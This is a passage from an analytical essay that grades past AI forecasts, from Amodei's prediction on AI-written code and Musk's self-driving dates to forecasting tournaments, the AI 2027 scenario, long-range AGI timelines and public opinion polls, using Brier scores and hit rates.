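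bits. In other words, the miss was 2.3 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on Amodei's. That is a reason to trust the sceptic somewhat more, but one miss of this size can't show that Amodei's forecasts are worthless.

Amodei at first overstated how far his missed prediction had come true. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said that it did on many teams, though not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. By early 2026 he was more careful. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said, "That happened, at least at some places".

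He forecast that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code, and because he said "may", the forecast can't be false. If he had said "will", it would have been badly wrong for the industry, because DX's average share of code written by AI was 27% in the quarter that included his deadline, 10 March 2026.

### What a share of code measures

Companies count AI-written code too differently to be ranked by it. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* lists figures from 20–30% for some Microsoft projects to 84% at the financial company Chime, which had reported 29% four months earlier. Some companies count new code, some count shipped code, and some include any AI-assisted work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

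In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*), but a company spokesperson said 70% to 90% that same month. Cherny also expected most of the industry to have similar figures "in the coming months", but he set no deadline by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

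Anthropic says AI wrote only a few percent of its merged code before February 2025, but *Who is using AI to code?* found that the share among US developers in general was 30% in December 2024. An AI company is unlikely to have used AI so much less than everyone else. The starting points probably differ because Anthropic could trace only code that Claude had added directly, whereas the researchers' software also recognised code that a developer had pasted in from a chatbot.

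Employees may have reasons to exaggerate how much they use AI. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google considers AI use in some performance reviews and that Meta has given some teams targets for it. DX warns that developers may overstate their use if they think it will help them at work. It treats its 52% figure as an estimate of how much coding people hand over to AI, not a count of lines.

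A high share of AI-written code also doesn't have to mean that people write less. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024 ($8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$). Anthropic's engineers probably do type less than before, because other software generates some of that 20% automatically, but the share alone doesn't show this. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

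Amodei told Patel that AI writing 90% of lines of code was "a very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He distinguishes between AI writing nearly all the lines, doing nearly all of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and reducing demand for engineers by 90%. He had already said in March 2025 that programmers would still have work to do, so he wasn't inventing this distinction to excuse a miss. But he could have prevented most of the confusion by naming the company and the kind of code he meant.

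### Claims that could hardly fail

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI believed the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution*, 2025).

The word "may" makes this forecast impossible to refute, and it isn't clear what an agent has to do to join a workforce. If it only has to do some paid work, OpenAI could make the forecast come true by releasing a product. The technology site BGR reports that within weeks OpenAI had released its first two agents, Operator, which uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which writes reports from online sources.

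A material change in companies' output is a harder condition to meet. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less than their programmers' productivity. With agents, the extra code was delayed because colleagues had to review it. So by the end of 2025 Altman was probably right about some software teams. Since programming is the work that agents do best, it would be surprising if they had changed the output of most other companies.

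OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 is a better forecast in that it had a fixed month. When the company set the goal in October 2025, Altman said it might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. It described the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities.

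OpenAI set the goal, measured the result and announced the success, so outsiders can do little more than judge whether the claim is plausible. Its own data are mixed. That autumn its agents finished 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and presumably a smaller share of tasks lasting days. But human interns also need help, and OpenAI's definition allows for it. Outsiders could have settled the question if OpenAI had published a list of tasks and a pass mark in October 2025. Without those, "intern" could mean anything from a student who needs checking every hour to one who can complete an experiment over several days unsupervised.

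### Musk's two records

In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Fortune, 2024). HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026. A year earlier, Musk had predicted full AGI by 2029 (The Irish Times, 2024).

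Musk evidently didn't think AI had met his prediction by the end of 2025, since in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. AI had also failed at 97.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in October 2025. He didn't define "smarter", though, so an admirer might argue that the prediction came true because AI could already recall more facts than anyone alive. If superintelligence arrived in November 2026, as he claimed, it came about eleven months after his original date, but very few people would accept that claim on the evidence he gave.

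His record on self-driving cars is longer and worse. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 he expected the decisive step toward self-driving to come that year. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front of each car in case something went wrong.

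Musk was right that driverless taxis were possible, but his dates for Tesla were wrong every year. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, the year for which Musk had promised a million robotaxis.

Someone who says "this year" for long enough will eventually be right, and that success will tell us very little. Musk's critics would learn more from whether the gap between his forecasts and the dates he predicts ever shrinks. For self-driving cars, it stayed at about a year or two for most of a decade. His AI forecasts have followed a different pattern so far, with the predicted date moving from 2029 to 2025 and then to 2026 or 2027.

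### Reading scans and being a radiologist

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By 2021, AI had matched specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of breast cancer in X-rays. US regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare them with older ones, talk to surgeons and carry out some procedures, and hospitals kept hiring them. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. In 2025, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about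 the timing but not the direction.

That is a fair description of his mistake, but his advice depended on the timing. A doctor in the US needs about five years of further training to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, patients would have faced a shortage from around 2021, when no AI could fill the gap.

Hinton's prediction covered only one profession. Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This was one of the first forecasts of its kind, and it was bolder than most of today's because it included physical work.

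In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, another of the field's founders, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The prediction was wrong, but it may be unfair to count it against him. His objection is also a good reason to look for a recording or transcript before grading anyone's predictions.

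### Why a list of misses gives no failure rate

People who doubt AI forecasts often compile longer lists like the table above. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 entries, including six from Musk, by 30 people in total. A list of missed predictions can't show that AI leaders are nearly always wrong.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the list because it has only the misses, not all the forecasts that have expired. Its 44 misses would be a failure rate of 88% if those 30 people made 50 checkable forecasts in total, but only 5% if they made 880. The list also leaves out most claims that are too vague to grade, and there is no neutral way to count them. Altman's forecast about agents would raise the failure rate if we counted it as a miss and lower it if we counted it as a hit.

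Only two of the 44 entries were too pessimistic. Forecasters may lean towards optimism, but a list of missed deadlines would contain mostly overoptimistic forecasts even if they didn't. If someone says in 2025 that AI will do something by 2035, and it happens in 2027, the forecast was far too cautious, but it won't appear on a list of misses because it met its deadline.

Forecasts with short deadlines also expire first. Suppose that in January 2025 ten people predict when the same milestone will be reached, with one deadline at the end of each year from 2025 to 2034, and that it is reached in the middle of 2030. At the end of 2026 only two of the forecasts have expired, and both are wrong, so the failure rate is 100%. By the end of 2034 all ten have expired, and five were right. Anyone who grades recent AI forecasts today is in a similar position to someone grading these at the end of 2026,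 because the forecasts that have expired are mostly the boldest ones.

Fame makes this worse, because the claims by Hinton, Musk and Amodei are famous partly for being so bold. Reporters had no reason to write headlines about a manager who correctly said in 2016 that AI would slowly become a useful aid to radiologists, so that forecast is hard to find now.

Some insiders seem to have been right, or too cautious. Jacobs reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said around April 2025 that AI would generate 95% of code within five years. Like Amodei, Scott apparently didn't say whose code he meant. At Google, AI's share of code rose from 25% to 75% in the 18 months to April 2026. At that rate it would pass 95% around the end of 2026, more than three years before Scott's deadline, although the last few percent may well take longer.

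Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues expected that in five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people program and talk like human beings. By 2024, this had more or less happened. His account is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was describing his expectations after the fact, and people remember their successes better than their failures. But in 2020 he and others at OpenAI published findings showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so the general direction is on record.

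### Why the famous dates came too early

Money is the most obvious explanation. Fortune noted in 2024 that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially those about products he is trying to sell. BGR described OpenAI's releases in early 2025 as part of a "massive money-raising campaign". Redwood points out that Amodei had an incentive to make progress look fast and to imply that his prediction had come true.

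But Hinton had no radiology product to sell, and Simon and Minsky were academics. They depended on research grants, which may have encouraged them a little, but they were as wrong as any chief executive, so the desire for investment can't be the whole explanation.

The early dates given by leaders of AI companies also have a less cynical explanation. A person who thinks human-level AI is 60 years away is unlikely to spend a career building it, or to persuade others to join, so the people who end up in charge are mostly those who expected it soon. Even if they were all honest, they would on average give earlier dates than other experts.

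Many of the errors come from treating a demonstration as if it were a product. In the US, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles that people drive, and a drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 2,800 miles. Average human drivers would have to make that trip nearly 30,000 times before we would expect one death, so a single perfect trip shows almost nothing about whether a self-driving car is as safe as they are. Hinton made much the same mistake when he saw that AI could read certain scans well and concluded that hospitals wouldn't need radiologists.

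Vague terms let a forecaster avoid finding out that a date was too early, though they don't make it too early. Hinton could say he meant only images, and Amodei that he meant only some companies. Both explanations are believable, and both men might have given more careful dates if they had needed to write down the narrower claim in advance.

Defenders of the leaders reply that the leaders see models months before the public does and usually get the direction right. Amodei's forecast about code partly supports this. He made it about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Code, when AI was writing a few percent of the company's merged code. An outsider extending the trend at that point would hardly have predicted that AI's share would reach 50% by October and over 80% by the following May. Amodei's forecast was too early, but it was much closer than the outsider's would have been.

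His advantage seems to have been much smaller outside his own company. By the time he had expected AI to be writing 90% of code, it was writing about half of Google's and probably a smaller share at most other firms. People there had to get permission to use the tools, learn how they worked and find time to review the results. Seeing an unreleased model doesn't help much with predicting any of that. So it makes sense to take insiders more seriously about what AI will be able to do within a year than about how soon everyone else will be using it.

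A forecaster can be right about the direction of AI progress and still get the shortest forecasts wrong. Amodei told Patel that progress since 2023 had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is very accurate for a trend that runs over a decade. But in the same interview he predicted that AI would be able to do programming work from start to finish in one or two years, and an error of a year or two would be as long as that forecast.

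Redwood worries that its criticism of Amodei will discourage leaders from making specific predictions. Amodei gave a number and a date, so people could show that he was wrong. Altman's prediction, hedged with "may", attracted much less criticism but was less informative. Redwood therefore wants to praise companies for making checkable forecasts about the next 3 to 12 months, such as which programming tasks AI will be able to do alone. It also asked Anthropic to publish an official figure for its AI-written code and explain what the figure counts. Anthropic has since done both, in the May 2026 figure and its footnote.

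## How forecasting panels and published scenarios have scored

Forecasting tournaments provide a failure rate, which a list of missed predictions cannot, because tournament organisers collect every answer before anyone knows the outcome and score them all by the same rule. Some people who publish detailed scenarios also later grade all their predictions, including those that never made headlines.

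### Scoring a probability

Tournaments usually score a forecast with the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Organisers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

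Forecasters do best under this rule by being honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is $p$ but reports $q$, she should expect to score

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, so her best choice is $q = p$. If she believes 70% but says 90% to sound bold, her expected score gets worse by 0.04.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But two well-calibrated forecasters can differ in skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and is also calibrated, gets a better (lower) score of 0.09 because she can tell which days are more likely to be wet.

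In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and make up about 1.5% of volunteers, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024).

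Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also bet on whether AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16%. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that if he lost, people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. That implies Christiano's figure was about 8%.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score |
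|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | About 8% | 0.85 |
| Subject experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Anyone who said 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether one forecaster looks slightly or much better than another. Yudkowsky thought gold was seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.25. Redwood Research scored Amodei's forecast about code in bits, and under that rule Yudkowsky would lead the superforecasters by 2.8 bits, more than twice the sceptic's lead over Amodei.

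### A tournament that ended just before ChatGPT

About one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen, so one very bad score doesn't show that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated. But the tournament also had questions about three AI benchmarks, and AI did better than expected on all three.

| AI achievement | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
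| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A better language model does better at all four tasks, so the four results weren't independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

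The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

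The tournament's forecasters were too pessimistic about the pace of AI progress but too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to get cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did in 2024.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This gives some support to methods like extrapolating METR's time horizons, at least over a few years. But many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits simple rules.

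At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Analysts then put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing prices and spending into a model by Cotra and got about 35% (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*). That is about nine times the superforecasters' own estimate, though they may have had good reasons to reject the model.

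Sarma and colleagues describe a contest on benchmark scores, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which other forecasters also underestimated progress.

### A year of forecasts by people who expect AI soon

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen in AI by the end of that year. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, many years earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

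| Question | When they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
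| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, where they expected AI to gain 27 points and it gained 47. Some had reasoned that developers would avoid publishing high scores because these would reveal dangerous hacking ability.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out when the two groups were combined.

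Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the true value, almost exactly what good calibration would produce. For revenue and public concern, the average was only 65%. This evidence is limited because only about a third of the respondents gave ranges, and everyone was predicting the same seven outcomes.

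Forecasters' ranges did worst on revenue, where only 58% contained the actual figure. This was partly because the survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an August figure for OpenAI, when by December 2024 it was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold.

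Many of the same people expected AI to worry the public much more than it did. A few thought over 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, because they expected job losses and fears about safety to become prominent within the year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was

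$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth, on AI's ability to persuade people, never resolved, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of rated risks.

Cotra came third in the survey despite badly underestimating revenue, one of the most important economic questions. Scoring her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she predicted only $17 billion and overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

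She was also about 80% confident that by the end of 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and about as confident that it couldn't organise a wedding for 100. She expected AI to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO, after it failed to solve the hardest one in 2025. Several systems got perfect scores in July, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). If she gave the IMO forecast exactly 80%, her Brier score on it is 0.04. The party and wedding forecasts will be harder to score, because she plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know AI well.

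She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the best human experts in every domain by 31 December 2026. That outcome is close to the strict reading of the claim that AI will soon do any non-physical task.

### Grading whole scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence during 2027. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

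That number depends on how they combined the grades. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so they averaged over categories to keep computing from dominating the result. This gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the story's $18 billion. The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The grade for time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether actual progress is compared with the curve first published, which contained an error, or the corrected one.

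The project also gave itself a poor grade on how much AI speeds up research. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, it attributed the grade mostly to a revised estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of 2025. If that starting point was lower than the project had thought, AI could have improved as quickly as predicted and still ended the year behind the scenario.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace causes a small delay at first and a large one later. The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs from about 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 moves it to 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Its authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

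This also explains why an outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was much more favorable. It found the world only about a month behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2025. Those events were due about three months after publication, so at 65% of the scenario's pace they would arrive only a month and a half late. The two assessments are therefore nearly compatible.

The project has since revised the 65%, and revenue has moved further ahead of the story.

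Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. It was not a prediction that every detail would come true. If a story has 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 12%. Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AGI was around 2031.

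Kokotajlo had earned attention with an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. The exceptions it lists include US limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which both happened earlier than he predicted, and a rise in AI propaganda, which didn't happen. But his blog post became famous because it was so accurate, so it isn't a fair sample of the scenarios people wrote in 2021.

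In his influential June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard from two years later rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction rated wrong was that freely available models would fall far behind. An assessment from March 2026 instead named revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time of the assessment was about $60 billion. Revenue has kept growing quickly since.

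The scorecard's "on track" grade can be generous. Aschenbrenner's prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 received it partly because of high GDPval scores. A grader who used the Remote Labor Index, on which AI still failed most projects that July, might well have called the prediction a miss.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The scoring method mattered most for the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits and five partial hits and so scored either 20% or 45%.

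In the editions from 2018 to 2024, the authors did best at predicting what AI companies would do and which products people would adopt, scoring 75% with half credit. They scored 38% on geopolitics and on investment. They say they were wrong about timing more often than direction. For example, they predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. They marked this a miss a year later, but it came true soon afterward.

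We can't say whether 57% is a good hit rate. The authors didn't give probabilities, so we can't calculate Brier scores, and they deliberately chose surprising events. Anyone could get a much higher hit rate with safe predictions, such as that no AI company would go bankrupt that year.

### Where the long-range dates stand

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. For one question, it defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. No other group's definition is as close to the claim that AI will do any non-physical task. In June 2026, the institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

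Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Combining the two medians gives roughly $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ by 2050, so the chance reaches 50% later than either headline date.

The question also depends on what panelists will say, because no existing test would settle it. This has already confused readers. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert estimated that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" scenario, which is different from estimating a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute had to correct an earlier report that presented such an answer as an ordinary probability.

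Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has much earlier dates. In July 2026, its median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system must hold a conversation well enough to pass for a person, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger system must pass a much harder conversation test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car.

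An AI could meet the stronger definition without being able to design a bathroom. It could also do all office work and still not meet the definition, because no robot could build the car. The 18-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the panel's forecast of 2050 is therefore partly due to their forecasting different things.

| Group | What AI must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four fairly easy tests | August 2028 |
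| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four harder tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, June 2026 | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if this century |
| Experts, June 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

Metaculus dates have moved much closer over the long run. Sarma and colleagues say that estimates of this kind fell from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030. The date on the stronger Metaculus question then slipped to 2033 by February 2026, and by July it had moved a few months earlier.

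The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in a similar way, moving them later during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August the group's dates had moved slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group now asks when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

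The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may still be underestimating how fast AI will progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude is correct, this happened about a year after the paper came out.

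The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in programming. But panelists disagree widely, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems in one very hard programming test by 2030.

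### What accuracy over one year can support

Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead have been fairly good, while broader groups of experts have often expected slower progress than occurred. This doesn't show that enthusiasts understand AI better than general experts do, because the forecasts were not equally hard. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made their predictions before ChatGPT, about events up to three years away, while AI Digest asked about a single year in which the trends were already clear. Enthusiasts might have done just as badly in 2022. They can also overestimate the pace of progress, as *AI 2027* did for 2025.

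The panel's recent forecasts are better evidence that general experts are slow, because its members had seen ChatGPT and everything after it.

Social effects have been harder to predict. Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern and propaganda. Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, since it grew faster than even the AI Digest's enthusiasts predicted.

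In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.39$). Since both groups predicted about equally well, the accuracy of their one-year forecasts gives us almost no reason to move towards either group's view of when AI will be able to do any task.

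The two groups can agree on next year's scores because their disagreement is often about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, have timelines that differ by decades. According to Epoch, a crucial reason is that Erdil has less confidence than Lifland in benchmarks as a measure of progress towards human-level AI. Both could forecast next year's FrontierMath score perfectly and still disagree about how well it measures that progress.

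Similarly, participants in the 2022 tournament who were more accurate about the near future didn't differ consistently from less accurate ones in their views about the risks humanity faces by 2100.

Errors can also grow over time. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, but revenue has no such limit. The AI Digest's median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year. If the same proportional error recurred every year, a four-year forecast would be too low by a factor of 13.

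Forecasters can improve at predicting benchmark scores by checking dozens of their predictions against results each year, but they can't practise predicting when AI will first do any non-physical task, because that can happen only once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Nearly all the AI leaders' current deadlines will also have passed by 2030.

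## What people say about AI in their lives now and in five years

The public also makes forecasts about AI when pollsters ask how much it will affect people's lives in five years. Pollsters have asked questions like this since at least 2017, so some of the forecasts can now be checked. Americans' forecasts have been poor so far. In 2023, most Americans expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, but in 2026 the share who said it had done so was barely higher than in 2023.

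### What Americans told Elon University

Rainie and Anderson report that in the Elon University poll of May 2026, 18% of people said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. The other 21% presumably expected it to take more than five years, or weren't sure.

The share of adults who had used an LLM in the past week rose quickly before the poll, from 52% in early 2025 to 65%, which makes the 18% look surprisingly low.

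The word "routine" probably lowers this figure. Of the LLM users polled, 49% said a chatbot had played a role in managing a medical condition, 34% in a change of career, 29% in a major financial decision and 17% in choosing where to live. Someone who moved to another city partly on a chatbot's advice could truthfully say that AI doesn't influence her daily routine, although it has affected her more than someone who asks it for a recipe every evening.

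The word "heavily" probably also reduces the share of adults who report an influence. In the same poll, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers. At least 65% of adults are users, so those who said this make up at least a quarter of all adults, more than the 18% who reported a heavy influence. Some people therefore worry about depending on AI but don't think it influences them heavily. The university's Imagining the Digital Future Center also found in May that 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with LLMs.

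Of the poll's 1,505 respondents, 1,163 (77%) were LLM users, while the published share of adults who had used an LLM that week was 65%. Some of the 1,163 may not have used one that week, or the poll's oversample may have brought in extra users, whose answers were then given less weight in the totals. If the oversample explains the whole difference, and everyone who reported a heavy influence was a weekly user, the 18% would have been about 21% without weighting, a change too small to matter next to the 45%.

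### Two statements in 32 countries

Since late 2021, Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether they agree with two statements: that products and services using AI have profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, and that they will do so in the next three to five. In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, which surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries, on average 54% agreed with the first statement and 66% with the second. The figures were 36% and 53% in the US, and 85% and 88% in China.

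Ipsos gives every country the same weight in these averages, so they don't describe the world's population. In the 2023 survey, for example, Ireland counted as much as India.

The same person can agree with both statements, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how many people expect a change but haven't felt one yet. Among Americans, that share is between 17% ($53 - 36 = 17$), if everyone who has already felt a change expects another, and 53%, if none of them do. In China, it is between 3% and 15%. Elon University's 45% is easier to interpret because it excludes everyone who already feels a heavy influence.

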